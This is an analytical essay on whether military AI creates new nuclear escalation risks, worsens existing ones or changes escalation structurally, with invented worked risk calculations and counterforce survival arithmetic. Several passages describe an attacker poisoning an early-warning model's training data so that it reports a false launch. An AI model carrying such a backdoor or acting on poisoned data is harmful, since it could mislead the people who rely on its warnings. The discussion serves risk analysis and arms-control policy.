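# Does military AI create new nuclear risks, worsen existing ones, or change how escalation works?

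## Nuclear escalation and the uses of AI that bear on it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. All nine are modernising their arsenals and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers software that identifies objects in satellite images, combines reports from many sensors, forecasts an opponent's moves, suggests a response or steers a drone after it loses its radio link. International talks on AI and nuclear weapons have centred on keeping a human in charge of the decision to launch. But AI can also affect what that person knows and how long they have to decide, even when the software has no connection to a nuclear weapon.

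In a June 2025 paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked whether military AI introduces new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens existing ones, or fundamentally changes how escalation works. They described several ways AI could raise the danger and did not choose between the three answers, although much of their wording ("exacerbate", "amplify") leans towards the second.

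If AI only makes familiar dangers more likely, it may be enough for governments to adapt the tools they already use to control crises, such as hotlines between leaders and agreements to notify each other of military activities. Norway and Russia did something similar in 2021, when they extended their agreement on incidents at sea to cover deep-sea remotely operated vehicles (Wan, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, 2026). The London think tank Chatham House proposed a US–Chinese AI hotline and talks on how to handle AI errors (*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal*, 2026).

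A hotline helps less if the trouble starts with a software failure that neither leader knows about, or if AI has changed what states build and how they plan to fight. Other measures become relevant in those cases. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Kimball also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would reduce dangers much older than AI, so types of remedy match types of risk only loosely.

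The existing tools have also deteriorated. Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, calls them frayed and points to the decline of the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, under which Russia and Western states exchanged military information. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. There has been some movement between the United States and China. An essay published by SIPRI (2026) examines progress on AI at their September 2026 summit.

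Specialists do not yet distinguish consistently between the three answers. In December 2025, Wan (2025) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that AI and other capabilities were "fundamentally changing notions of escalation", which suggests a change in how escalation works. A month later, Wan wrote of new potential pathways to nuclear use, which suggests new risks. Both statements concern AI together with cyber, space and other technologies. Telling the answers apart requires explicit tests, and these require some definitions first.

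### What counts as nuclear escalation

In nuclear escalation, a crisis or conventional war intensifies until a state uses nuclear weapons. Along the way, the fighting crosses a threshold that at least one side considers critical. An attacker can easily misjudge that threshold because states deliberately keep it vague and sometimes move it. In 2024, for example, Russia expanded the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons to include aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed state's support. It also listed drones among the air attacks that could prompt nuclear use.

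Analysts classify escalation by what the escalating side intended. In deliberate escalation, a state intensifies a conflict on purpose. For example, a state that is losing a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance or force a settlement.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases. Those bases probably have nuclear missions, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). If Pakistan had mistaken the strikes for an attempt to disarm it and replied with a nuclear weapon, the escalation would have been inadvertent on India's part. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

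Accidental escalation starts with an error or an unauthorised act. For example, a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles, and a leader orders retaliation against an attack that never happened. The leader intends to fire, but the escalation is still accidental because a mistake started it. Accidental escalation can be hard to distinguish from inadvertent escalation when the mistake is a misreading of a real event.

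### First strikes and the forces that deter them

Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, which also requires that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. Under that definition, a technology can damage stability through an arms race alone, years before any crisis. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about escalation.

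Strategic stability depends mainly on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Putting missiles on submarines at sea, on trucks or in hardened silos helps them survive. A state that cannot destroy its opponent's nuclear forces has little to gain from striking first, because the opponent would retaliate.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's military forces, in this context mainly its nuclear forces and the command posts that would order retaliation. Such attacks can also use non-nuclear weapons. A precise conventional missile can wreck a mobile launcher if the attacker knows where the launcher is, and a cyberattack might cut the link between a leader and the forces. Counterforce therefore depends heavily on finding targets, which is one reason AI for surveillance is part of the debate about nuclear escalation.

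Multiple-warhead missiles show how counterforce creates pressure to act early. One of these missiles can destroy as many as ten missiles in their silos, each of which may also carry several warheads. A government that expects an attack may therefore feel it has to use its silo-based weapons before it loses them.

Launch on warning is one response to this fear. A state keeps the option of retaliating when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Launching early saves the missiles from destruction, but leaders must decide within minutes, based on sensor data. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to launch this way.

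Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that warn of attack and transmit launch decisions. Su and colleagues point out that the US definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction and management of forces. In China, the term refers mainly to software and applications in the technical systems for command and control. Two governments could therefore promise to restrict AI in NC3 but mean different systems.

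Nuclear and conventional forces can also share bases, weapons, sensors or communications, an overlap known as entanglement. US early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. Kristensen and Korda count five states with dual-capable missiles in service (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) and seven with dual-capable aircraft. Such weapons leave a defender unsure which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries, and an attacker unsure whether destroying a launcher in a conventional war will look like the start of a nuclear one.

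### Where AI enters

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three areas in which military AI could affect the risk of nuclear escalation: NC3, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and non-nuclear military systems.

Within NC3, AI can help to detect an attack, select and track targets, and prepare information for decision-makers. Missile-warning systems already use rule-based programs to recognise a launch and work out its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for confirmation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count these programs as AI and observe that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. The new step would be to replace these programs, which always give the same output for the same input, with machine-learning systems whose reasoning operators cannot trace.

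Every nuclear-armed state is secretive about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, so it is hard to establish from outside how much these systems use AI. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI serves mainly in support functions, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and plays little part in targeting, launch authority or crisis decisions.

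The best-known case of AI in a delivery vehicle is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo that will reportedly steer itself to its target once released. Russia claimed to have tested it in October 2025. In November, Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon. The submarine may enter service in late 2026. A human can still order the torpedo's release, so an autonomous delivery vehicle does not require an autonomous decision to start a nuclear war.

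The third area is the largest, and it is included mainly because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. AI may guide a conventional strike on a base that also houses nuclear weapons, or direct a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both kinds of force. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they will keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, but such a promise does not necessarily cover the software used in a conventional operation.

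One use of AI that bears on nuclear escalation is the decision-support system, software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human who decides. Suppose a rival's mobile missile launchers leave their garrison during a crisis. A descriptive system would mark the movement on a map and combine it with radio intercepts and satellite images. A predictive system would estimate whether the launchers are on exercise, hiding from attack or preparing to fire. A prescriptive system would list possible responses and might rank them.

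The predictive task is unlike much of what computers do well. A computer can use physics to calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but the reason for moving the launchers depends on the intentions of the people who gave the order. Historical data offer limited help because there have been few nuclear crises. Even the descriptive task can affect judgment, since a commander who sees the launchers outlined in red may draw a different conclusion from one who reads about them in a routine log. All three functions can therefore influence a decision that a human formally makes.

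The other use is autonomy in weapons and surveillance, where AI does some of the searching, identifying, aiming or navigating. A drone may recognise an aircraft on a runway without an operator's help, and a network of sensors may follow a vehicle from one satellite pass to the next. Even if the owner of such systems has no plan to use them, a rival government that believes its launchers have become easier to find has reason to worry about its second-strike capability.

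### Why the same system matters more in some states

An error in a decision-support system has different consequences in Russia than in India. The table gives some of the reasons for four states, using estimates and descriptions from Kristensen and Korda, Chernavskikh and Palayer, and Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Peacetime readiness | Policy on first use | Who authorises launch |
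|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | part of the force ready within minutes | reserves the option | the president alone |
| United States | about 3,700 | part of the force ready within minutes | reserves the option | the president alone |
| China | about 620 | most warheads in storage; perhaps up to 34 deployed | no first use | Central Military Commission |
| India | about 190 | most warheads in storage; perhaps a few on one submarine | no first use, with an exception for chemical or biological attack | Political Council chaired by the prime minister |

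The more ready a state's nuclear weapons are to launch, the less time there is to catch a mistake. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. If a warning system in either country misreads its data, only one leader has to believe the false report for a launch to be ordered, and that leader may have just minutes to assess it. If a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, crews must mount them before launch, and someone may notice the error in that time. Requiring several people to agree on a launch means more people can object, but this offers little protection if they all rely on the same flawed assessment.

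A no-first-use policy should also make a state less inclined to escalate, since it rules out using nuclear weapons to respond to a conventional defeat. It protects less against false alarms, because a government that wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack can retaliate without breaking its promise. Rivals may doubt the promise, too, and plan as though it did not exist.

Missiles fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrive sooner than missiles that cross an ocean, which leaves less time to check a warning. Submarines that patrol close to an opponent's coast can also shorten this time between distant states. Proximity may also discourage nuclear use, because a government that attacks a neighbour risks fallout on its own territory.

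The size of an arsenal matters mostly for the other use of AI, autonomy that helps find and strike targets. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied forces to remain relatively secure in the near term, because an attacker would have to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases at the same time. North Korea, with around 60 warheads, and Pakistan, with about 170, have less margin for losses. The states most exposed to better surveillance are therefore different from those most exposed to a faulty warning.

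China is moving between these positions. Chernavskikh and Palayer link its build-up in part to fear of advanced US conventional weapons, and the build-up should make its forces harder to eliminate. But China is also developing an early-warning system and moving toward keeping its missiles at higher readiness. The more warheads it keeps on missiles in peacetime, the more vulnerable it will be to false alarms, as the United States and Russia already are.

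## How to tell a new risk from a worsened one or a structural change

Suppose that China's early-warning system uses machine learning and reports American missiles that do not exist. Warning systems have always produced false alarms, so AI may only have made this one more likely. The software may instead have failed in a way that older programs cannot, which would make the risk new. Or the main problem may be that China had missiles ready to launch at all, perhaps because it feared that AI would help the United States find them. All three explanations could be true of the same alarm, so an analyst needs a separate test for each.

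### A test for each answer

A risk is new if its pathway would disappear or become negligible without the AI. A pathway is a chain of events from a trigger, through failed checks, to nuclear use. A military without machine learning would still watch for missiles, using rule-based programs and more analysts, so the test compares the AI with whatever would do its job instead.

Data poisoning is a candidate for a new risk. An attacker adds altered examples to a warning model's training data, and the model later mistakes a harmless pattern for a launch. A rule-based program does not learn from examples, so this attack would not work on it.

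A worsened risk has the same triggers and checks as before, but the triggers occur more often or the checks fail more often. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is an example. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI, point out that armed forces have long used automated systems that encourage it. Even operators who fully understand a program may lack the time to assess its output. Opaque machine-learning models make the output harder to challenge, but the operator's mistake is the same.

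To identify a structural change, analysts can examine states' choices, asking whether a government would now adopt a different posture, build different forces or give decisions to different people. They can also ask whether an event on one pathway would now set off another. If a state comes to believe that a rival's AI can find its mobile missiles, and therefore adopts a policy of launching on warning, every false alarm and misread exercise becomes more dangerous, including those that involve no AI. This can happen without the rival's AI malfunctioning, and even if it works less well than the state fears.

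AI could also lower the risk, which is a fourth possible answer. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, suggest that AI could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis and so misjudge their opponents less often. A reduction can also be structural, as when a government trusts its warning system and may therefore feel able to take missiles off alert. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay makes the related argument that simulating many crises could show leaders which postures leave them little margin for error. If governments then changed those postures, AI would have altered how escalation works and made it less likely.

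### Adding up the pathways

A simple sum makes the tests easier to apply. Each pathway contributes three numbers, multiplied together:

R = (t₁ × f₁ × u₁) + (t₂ × f₂ × u₂) + …

R, the expected number of nuclear uses per year, is the sum of t × f × u over all pathways. For each pathway, t is the number of triggers per year, f is the chance that the checks fail after a trigger, and u is the chance that this failure ends in nuclear use. A worsened risk raises t, f or u in an existing term of the sum, and a new risk adds a term. A structural change changes the numbers in many terms at once, or makes one term depend on another. If R falls, AI has lowered the overall risk, even if some terms have grown.

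The sum suits accidents best, but it can also describe deliberate escalation. The trigger might be a war that a state is losing, and the main check is its leader's fear of retaliation. That check fails if the leader believes that a first strike would destroy the opponent's nuclear forces.

In an example with invented numbers, a state's warning system produces five serious false alarms a year. A duty crew examines each alarm and wrongly accepts one in 100. A second team checks the alarm against a different sensor and also errs one time in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both checks therefore fail for one alarm in 10,000. When that happens, the leader orders a launch one time in ten. Multiplying 5 by 1/10,000 and by 1/10 gives one mistaken launch every 20,000 years on average.

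| Invented case | Triggers per year | Chance that both checks fail | Chance that the leader then launches | One launch every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20,000 years |
| The crew trusts AI software too readily | 5 | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 5,000 years |
| The crew trusts it too readily, but it prevents nine in ten false alarms | 0.5 | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 50,000 years |
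| A saboteur poisons the software's training data | 0.02 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 years |
| Two rivals' systems react to each other | 5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 400 years |

If the crew trusts the software too much and accepts four false alarms in 100 instead of one, AI has worsened an existing risk by making a mistaken launch four times as likely. But if the software also prevents nine in ten false alarms, a mistaken launch becomes less likely than it was without AI. An experiment that measured only the crew's errors would miss this improvement.

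The saboteur adds a new pathway to launch. The attack succeeds only once in 50 years, but the saboteur designs the false picture to satisfy both checks, so the checks fail far more often than they do for an ordinary error. The old pathway still exists, and the two together produce about one launch every 6,700 years.

In the last case, the state and its rival each use AI to watch the other's launchers, and each automatically raises its own alert when it detects preparations to fire. The first state's crew fails to catch a false alarm, and the state readies its missiles. The rival's software correctly detects this and readies the rival's missiles in turn. When the first state's second team looks for confirmation of the attack, it sees the rival preparing to fire, so its error rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

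The danger has grown fiftyfold, although neither side's software has misread the other's launchers. An engineer who tested each state's system alone would find nothing wrong and still estimate one launch in 20,000 years. The chance of failure in one state now depends on how the other reacts, so an analyst can no longer estimate the terms separately and add them up.

A change of posture can affect many pathways to nuclear use at once. If a state adopts launch on warning and its leader becomes five times as likely to fire after a failed check, every pathway that ends in this leader's decision becomes five times as dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews with experts and several published probability models bear on what the real numbers might be.

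### What earlier frameworks add

Several researchers have classified the effects of technology on nuclear risk, mostly using other categories, and they define "new" differently. The physicist Christopher Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, calls a technology new if no military has yet openly deployed it on a significant scale. The political scientist Andrew Futter (2022), in *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, uses "new" for technology that militaries have recently deployed and "emerging" for technology that nobody has yet demonstrated. Both definitions concern the technology and leave open whether the risk is new, since a recently deployed missile may only pose the same dangers as the one it replaced.

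Futter's work comes closest to SIPRI's question. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, Futter (2022) examines five disruptive dynamics and concludes that the nature of nuclear risk is changing, in many cases for the worse, but that the problem remains fundamentally political. In a talk a few months earlier, *“Emerging” Technologies and Deterrence Stability in the 21st Century*, Futter (2021) discussed five developments and how new each was: better sensors, hypersonic missiles, missile defence, more complex conflict in space and the information environment, and AI with automation.

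In the talk, Futter said AI was less new than some might think, since cruise missiles, early-warning systems and the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for semi-automatic retaliation had already used automation. He saw missile defence as an old problem that was getting worse. Most of these judgements describe existing risks that have worsened.

Futter also describes a structural change. Most earlier advances were in nuclear weapons themselves and made second-strike forces more secure, but today a state may be able to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces with conventional missiles or cyberattacks, without breaking the norm against nuclear use. Trinkunas and Lin add that a non-nuclear attacker might expect the victim to hesitate before retaliating with nuclear weapons. If so, the attacker's best choice has changed, which meets the test for a structural change. Neither argument depends on AI alone,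 because precision weapons and digital networks also make such attacks possible.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides risks by their cause, which can be accident, misuse or structure. An accident is a system behaving in unintended ways, and misuse is a person using it unethically. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Structural causes are the earlier incentives that make a harmful step likely. The paper's example is the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to start the First World War even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

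Their test for structural risk is whether the danger would stay much the same if one party behaved differently. In the invented case of the two rivals, if one state switched off its automatic alert, it would stop confirming its opponent's false alarms. But the opponent's alert would still confirm the first state's false alarms, so about half the danger would remain.

Accidents can also have structural causes. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to stop. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. A government might likewise field an unreliable warning model because it believes its rival already has one. An investigator who looked only at the model would miss this pressure and call the resulting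 false alarm an accident.

A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that one could define structural risk as risk in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that this would leave the category with vague boundaries. Under the narrower definition used here, a risk is structural only if states' incentives, forces or decision processes change in a way that affects many pathways or links them together, so pressure to hurry is not enough on its own.

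Chyba offers eleven questions, of which four concern how fast a technology advances and spreads, four concern deterrence and defence, and three concern decisions in a crisis. Several correspond to parts of the sum. Chyba asks whether an opponent could mistake the use of a technology for preparation for a first strike, which would produce more triggers; whether the technology leaves leaders less time to decide, which would weaken the checks; and whether an opponent would become more likely to launch first or on warning, which would be a change of posture. Chyba does not ask whether the danger existed before.

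Chyba's main lesson for classification is that a technology's effect depends on where and how states deploy it. Multiple-warhead missiles, for example, are less tempting targets on submarines that nobody can find than in silos. Similarly, the effect on risk of AI that tracks mobile missiles would depend on how a state that fears such tracking responds. The state could build decoys, which would protect its missiles but make arms control harder. It could also jam the tracking satellites, which the other side might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack, or adopt launch on warning.

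In *Evaluating Escalation* (2023), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg criticises studies that compare a single new technology with traditional forces. He surveyed foreign policy experts in several countries and used their answers to rank the means states use to apply force. The more physically present and visible an action is, the higher it ranks on this escalation ladder. By this logic, a drone attack may provoke less than an attack by a piloted aircraft.

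AI could then make each attack less escalatory but also tempt states to attack more often, and the total risk would depend on both effects. The ladder does not settle whether that total rises or falls, because it ranks attacks by their means and not by their target. A government that has just lost nuclear missile launchers may care little that a drone destroyed them rather than a piloted aircraft.

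Matthijs Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

1. AI takes part in nuclear decisions, for example by authorising launches or drawing up lists of targets without human review.
2. AI makes conflict faster and leaves less time for decisions.
3. AI fails in a supporting system, such as the electricity grid or a vehicle that carries warheads.
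4. AI spreads false information that reaches the public and decision-makers.
5. AI helps attackers break into nuclear command systems.
6. The wider use of military AI upsets strategic stability, for example when naval drones track missile submarines.

Hardly anything on this list seems to pass the test for a new risk. Without AI, states could still automate launches, as the Soviet Union partly did. Wars could still speed up, power grids could still fail, propagandists could still lie and hackers could still attack command systems. Navies tracked submarines long before they had AI. The sixth item may describe a structural change, and most of the others look like worsened risks.

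### Where the tests can mislead

Whether a risk counts as new depends partly on how it is worded. "A warning system gives a false report" describes an old pathway, while "an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model mistakes a weather satellite's launch for an attack" describes one that cannot exist without machine learning. Adding detail makes a risk look newer, because any event is unique if it is described in enough detail.

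Attempts to sabotage missiles electronically before launch are also hard to classify. Futter calls this form of missile defence "new and novel" but adds that it may be only the latest version of pre-emption, and both descriptions are accurate. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, sees a related problem in policy debates, where people discuss disruptive technologies either as a single abstract danger or through individual cases that supposedly represent them all.

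One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to treat two pathways as separate if a safeguard that stops one would not stop the other. Training officers to question what they see on a screen helps against a wrong report whatever caused it, so there is little reason to divide automation bias by type of software. But if a model has been poisoned, a second sensor offers no protection when its data passes through the same model, and the operators would need to inspect the training data instead. By this rule, data poisoning is a new pathway, though people can still disagree about how different two safeguards have to be.

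Whether a risk counts as new also depends on how AI is defined. An analyst who follows Mishra and Reiner in including rule-based warning programs has to imagine a world without decades of automation, and many familiar false alarms would then count as AI risks. If AI means only machine learning, those programs belong to the world without AI, and fewer risks count as new.

Nuclear risk would change even without military AI. Maas and colleagues list other trends that raise it: hostility between major powers, rearmament and other new weapons, such as very fast missiles. The proper comparison for 2026 is therefore a 2026 without military AI in which New START has still expired, and nobody can observe that world. If false alarms doubled after a state installed AI, part of the increase might come from a tenser rival testing more missiles.

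A risk may also depend on several technologies at once. In Chyba's account, to threaten mobile missiles a state needs many satellites, AI to interpret their images, and weapons fast enough to strike before the launcher moves. If any one of these is missing, the risk may disappear. AI therefore passes the test for a new risk, but so do the satellites and the fast weapons, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole danger to AI. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge goes further and treats technology as an intervening variable, through which political causes of escalation take effect.

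A single system can also have more than one kind of effect. Warning software might reduce false alarms, which lowers an existing risk; make officers less careful, which worsens one; and lead a rival to keep more missiles on alert, which is a structural change. It makes sense to classify each effect rather than the system as a whole, and then assess their combined effect.

A new risk need not be large. In the invented example, the poisoned model produces a launch every 10,000 years. If the crew's old error rate rose from one in 100 to four in 100, the danger would be twice as great, but the risk would not be new. Futter also separates novelty from size when discussing hypersonic missiles. Futter doubts that they offer much that is new, because they fly at speeds similar to those of existing missiles, but they may still make misperception and inadvertent escalation more likely.

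### What would count as evidence

Nuclear use is too rare to show which answer is right. Trinkunas and Lin observe that cyber operations, satellite intelligence and advanced missiles in the war in Ukraine have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation, but this is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the danger had risen fiftyfold, from one launch every 20,000 years to one every 400, as in the invented example, the chance of four years without a launch would still be about 99 per cent.

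Researchers therefore have to study earlier steps: the triggers, the checks and the choices that governments make. The table lists observations that would help.

| Answer | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New risk | A failure in an exercise or incident that disappears when older software handles the same data, and that existing checks do not catch | Older software or human analysts make the same mistake |
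| Worsened risk | Familiar errors become more frequent, or officers catch fewer of them, when AI is in use and other conditions are equal | Error rates stay the same or fall, or the error had no earlier equivalent |
| Structural change | States alter their alert levels, arsenals or launch procedures because of a rival's AI, or one state's automated response makes another's error more likely | Postures stay the same after a rival deploys AI, or had already changed for other reasons |
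| Lower risk | Fewer false reports reach leaders and officers still catch the remaining errors, or states relax their alert levels | Officers' lapses or a rival's reaction cancel out the improvement |

Evidence for a worsened risk is the easiest to produce. Researchers can give two groups of officers the same task, provide AI advice to only one group, and compare their errors. Such a trial shows how one check performs, but not how many real alarms occur or how a rival would react.

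A failure in the laboratory is only a first step towards showing a new risk. Even if researchers prove that an attacker can poison a model of the type used in warning systems, they would still have to show that an attacker could reach the real system and that no later check would stop the resulting false report.

Structural changes can be publicly visible, because satellites can photograph new silos and governments announce new doctrines. The reasons for these changes are harder to establish. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the American conventional weapons that worry China to become more autonomous, so it is plausible that AI has contributed to China's build-up. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to know what Chinese planners would have built if they had expected American weapons to improve without AI.

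## Theoretical arguments about AI and the incentive to strike first

If Chinese planners fear that AI will expose their missiles, they can draw on a well-developed theory. In this theory, a rival could use AI to sift data from satellites, radars and underwater microphones, find the mobile launchers and submarines a state has hidden, and destroy them with precise missiles or autonomous drones. The state could no longer be sure of retaliating, so the rival would have less to fear from striking first. To protect itself, the state may scatter its launchers early in a crisis, allow field commanders to fire them, or build more, and each of these precautions can alarm the rival.

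### What AI adds to counterforce

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) make the best-known version of the argument in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes their longer article on what they call a new era of counterforce. States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them (in silos and bunkers), hiding them, and building many of them. Lieber and Press think all three protections have weakened.

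Hardening has lost the most effectiveness. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance today at about 90 per cent. An attacker that aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos could expect to destroy about 180 of them now, compared with about 18 in 1985. Aiming a second warhead at each silo would leave about two silos intact, if the warheads fail independently.

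AI had little to do with this improvement, which came from better submarine navigation and missile guidance and would remain if every military stopped using machine learning. The vulnerability of silos therefore does not count as a new risk from AI, and it is hard to call it a risk that AI has worsened.

AI matters because of its effect on concealment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Steve Fetter and Jaganath Sankaran (2024) describe in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* how the number of sensors has grown enormously since then. The American company Planet has 21 small satellites that photograph a given place six times a day on average, and it plans to reach 30.

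Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to cost too much. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and would still image a given area only 20–40 per cent of the time.

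The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each one surveys the ground at about one-hundredth the rate of the satellites in the 2007 plan, so continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. Analysts could not look through so many images by eye, so a military using the satellites against moving launchers would need software to pick out the few vehicles of interest.

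If AI makes a disarming strike more feasible, it worsens an existing risk rather than creating a new one. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine that went to sea during parts of the Cold War.

### Counting the survivors

How much closer depends on arithmetic that favours the defender, at least at first. Suppose a state has N launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability d, independently of the rest. The attacker destroys all of them with probability d multiplied by itself N times, so:

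Chance that at least one launcher survives = 1 − dᴺ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would almost certainly suffer retaliation from a force of 100, because about ten launchers would survive on average. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need to succeed against each launcher 99.9 per cent of the time if there were 10, and 99.99 per cent of the time if there were 100.

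The probability d also combines several steps, because the attacker has to detect a launcher, recognise it, track it until the weapon arrives, and hit it. Better software helps with the first three. Even if it performed them perfectly, d would be 90 per cent if the attacker fired one missile at each launcher and missiles worked nine times in ten.

Now suppose the searches are not independent. All the launchers might send a distinctive radio signal that a model has been trained to recognise, or report their positions over a network that the attacker has broken into. Say the attacker's method has a 90 per cent chance of exposing every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of exposing none, and that the attacker destroys every launcher it finds. Each launcher's chance of surviving is the same as before, but the chance that at least one survives is now 10 per cent, whether the state has 10 launchers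 or 1,000.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the shared method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the attacker falls back on separate searches with d at 90 per cent when it fails. The chance that at least one launcher survives is then 33 per cent with 10 launchers and 50 per cent with 100. Adding more launchers cannot raise this chance above 50 per cent.

Having different types of launcher protects a state's missiles more than having larger numbers of them. If a state has missiles on trucks, submarines and aircraft, an attacker might need three separate methods to find them. If each method had a 90 per cent chance of working, all three would work only 73 per cent of the time. A worried state therefore has a reason to diversify its forces, which is one of the reactions Su and colleagues expect.

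Gradual improvements in searching for launchers threaten small arsenals but not large ones. Having more launchers of one type gives no advantage, however, against a breakthrough that exposes all of them. The United Kingdom keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it is more vulnerable to a single advance in submarine detection than the United States, which also has bombers and silos.

If a first strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a state that cut its force from 100 launchers to 10 would go from near-certain retaliation to a 65 per cent chance of it. Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear reductions could be destabilising, and that the gap between the strongest nuclear powers and the rest will widen.

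Whether 65 per cent is low depends on what it takes to deter a government. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes a continuum of opinion, with optimists at one end who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. Their view is plausible because a leader considering a first strike would still face a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

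### From vulnerability to an early strike

Vulnerable forces lead to war only if someone concludes that striking is better than waiting. A second calculation with invented numbers shows when that might happen. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if it were struck first. If its rival's forces are secure, retaliation for a first strike would cause it 95 units of harm, so attacking would reduce its expected losses only if it put the chance of the rival attacking above 95 per cent. If AI helped it destroy most of those forces, and retaliation would then cause only 10 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

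By the same reasoning, the weaker side has much less incentive to attack. Its missiles would leave most of the rival's forces intact, so it would still suffer about 95 units in return. It can, however, prepare to fire the moment an attack seems certain. Trinkunas and Lin expect vulnerable states to consider launch on warning, to lower their thresholds for nuclear use, and to give commanders in the field advance authority to fire in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders.

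Scattering the launchers is a milder response, but it is also risky. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival does not need to track mobile missiles continuously. If its satellites can see crews preparing to leave the base, it may believe it has only a short time to destroy the missiles before they leave.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, calls the idea that a threatened state must "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. He argues that a state in a crisis has many options besides suffering a disarming attack or launching one, and that starting a nuclear war is the riskiest option.

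This is a good objection to the claim that a weak state would deliberately fire first. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because a government can adopt launch on warning or delegate authority in peacetime without choosing war. This structural change in posture is the most plausible way for AI-assisted counterforce to raise nuclear risk.

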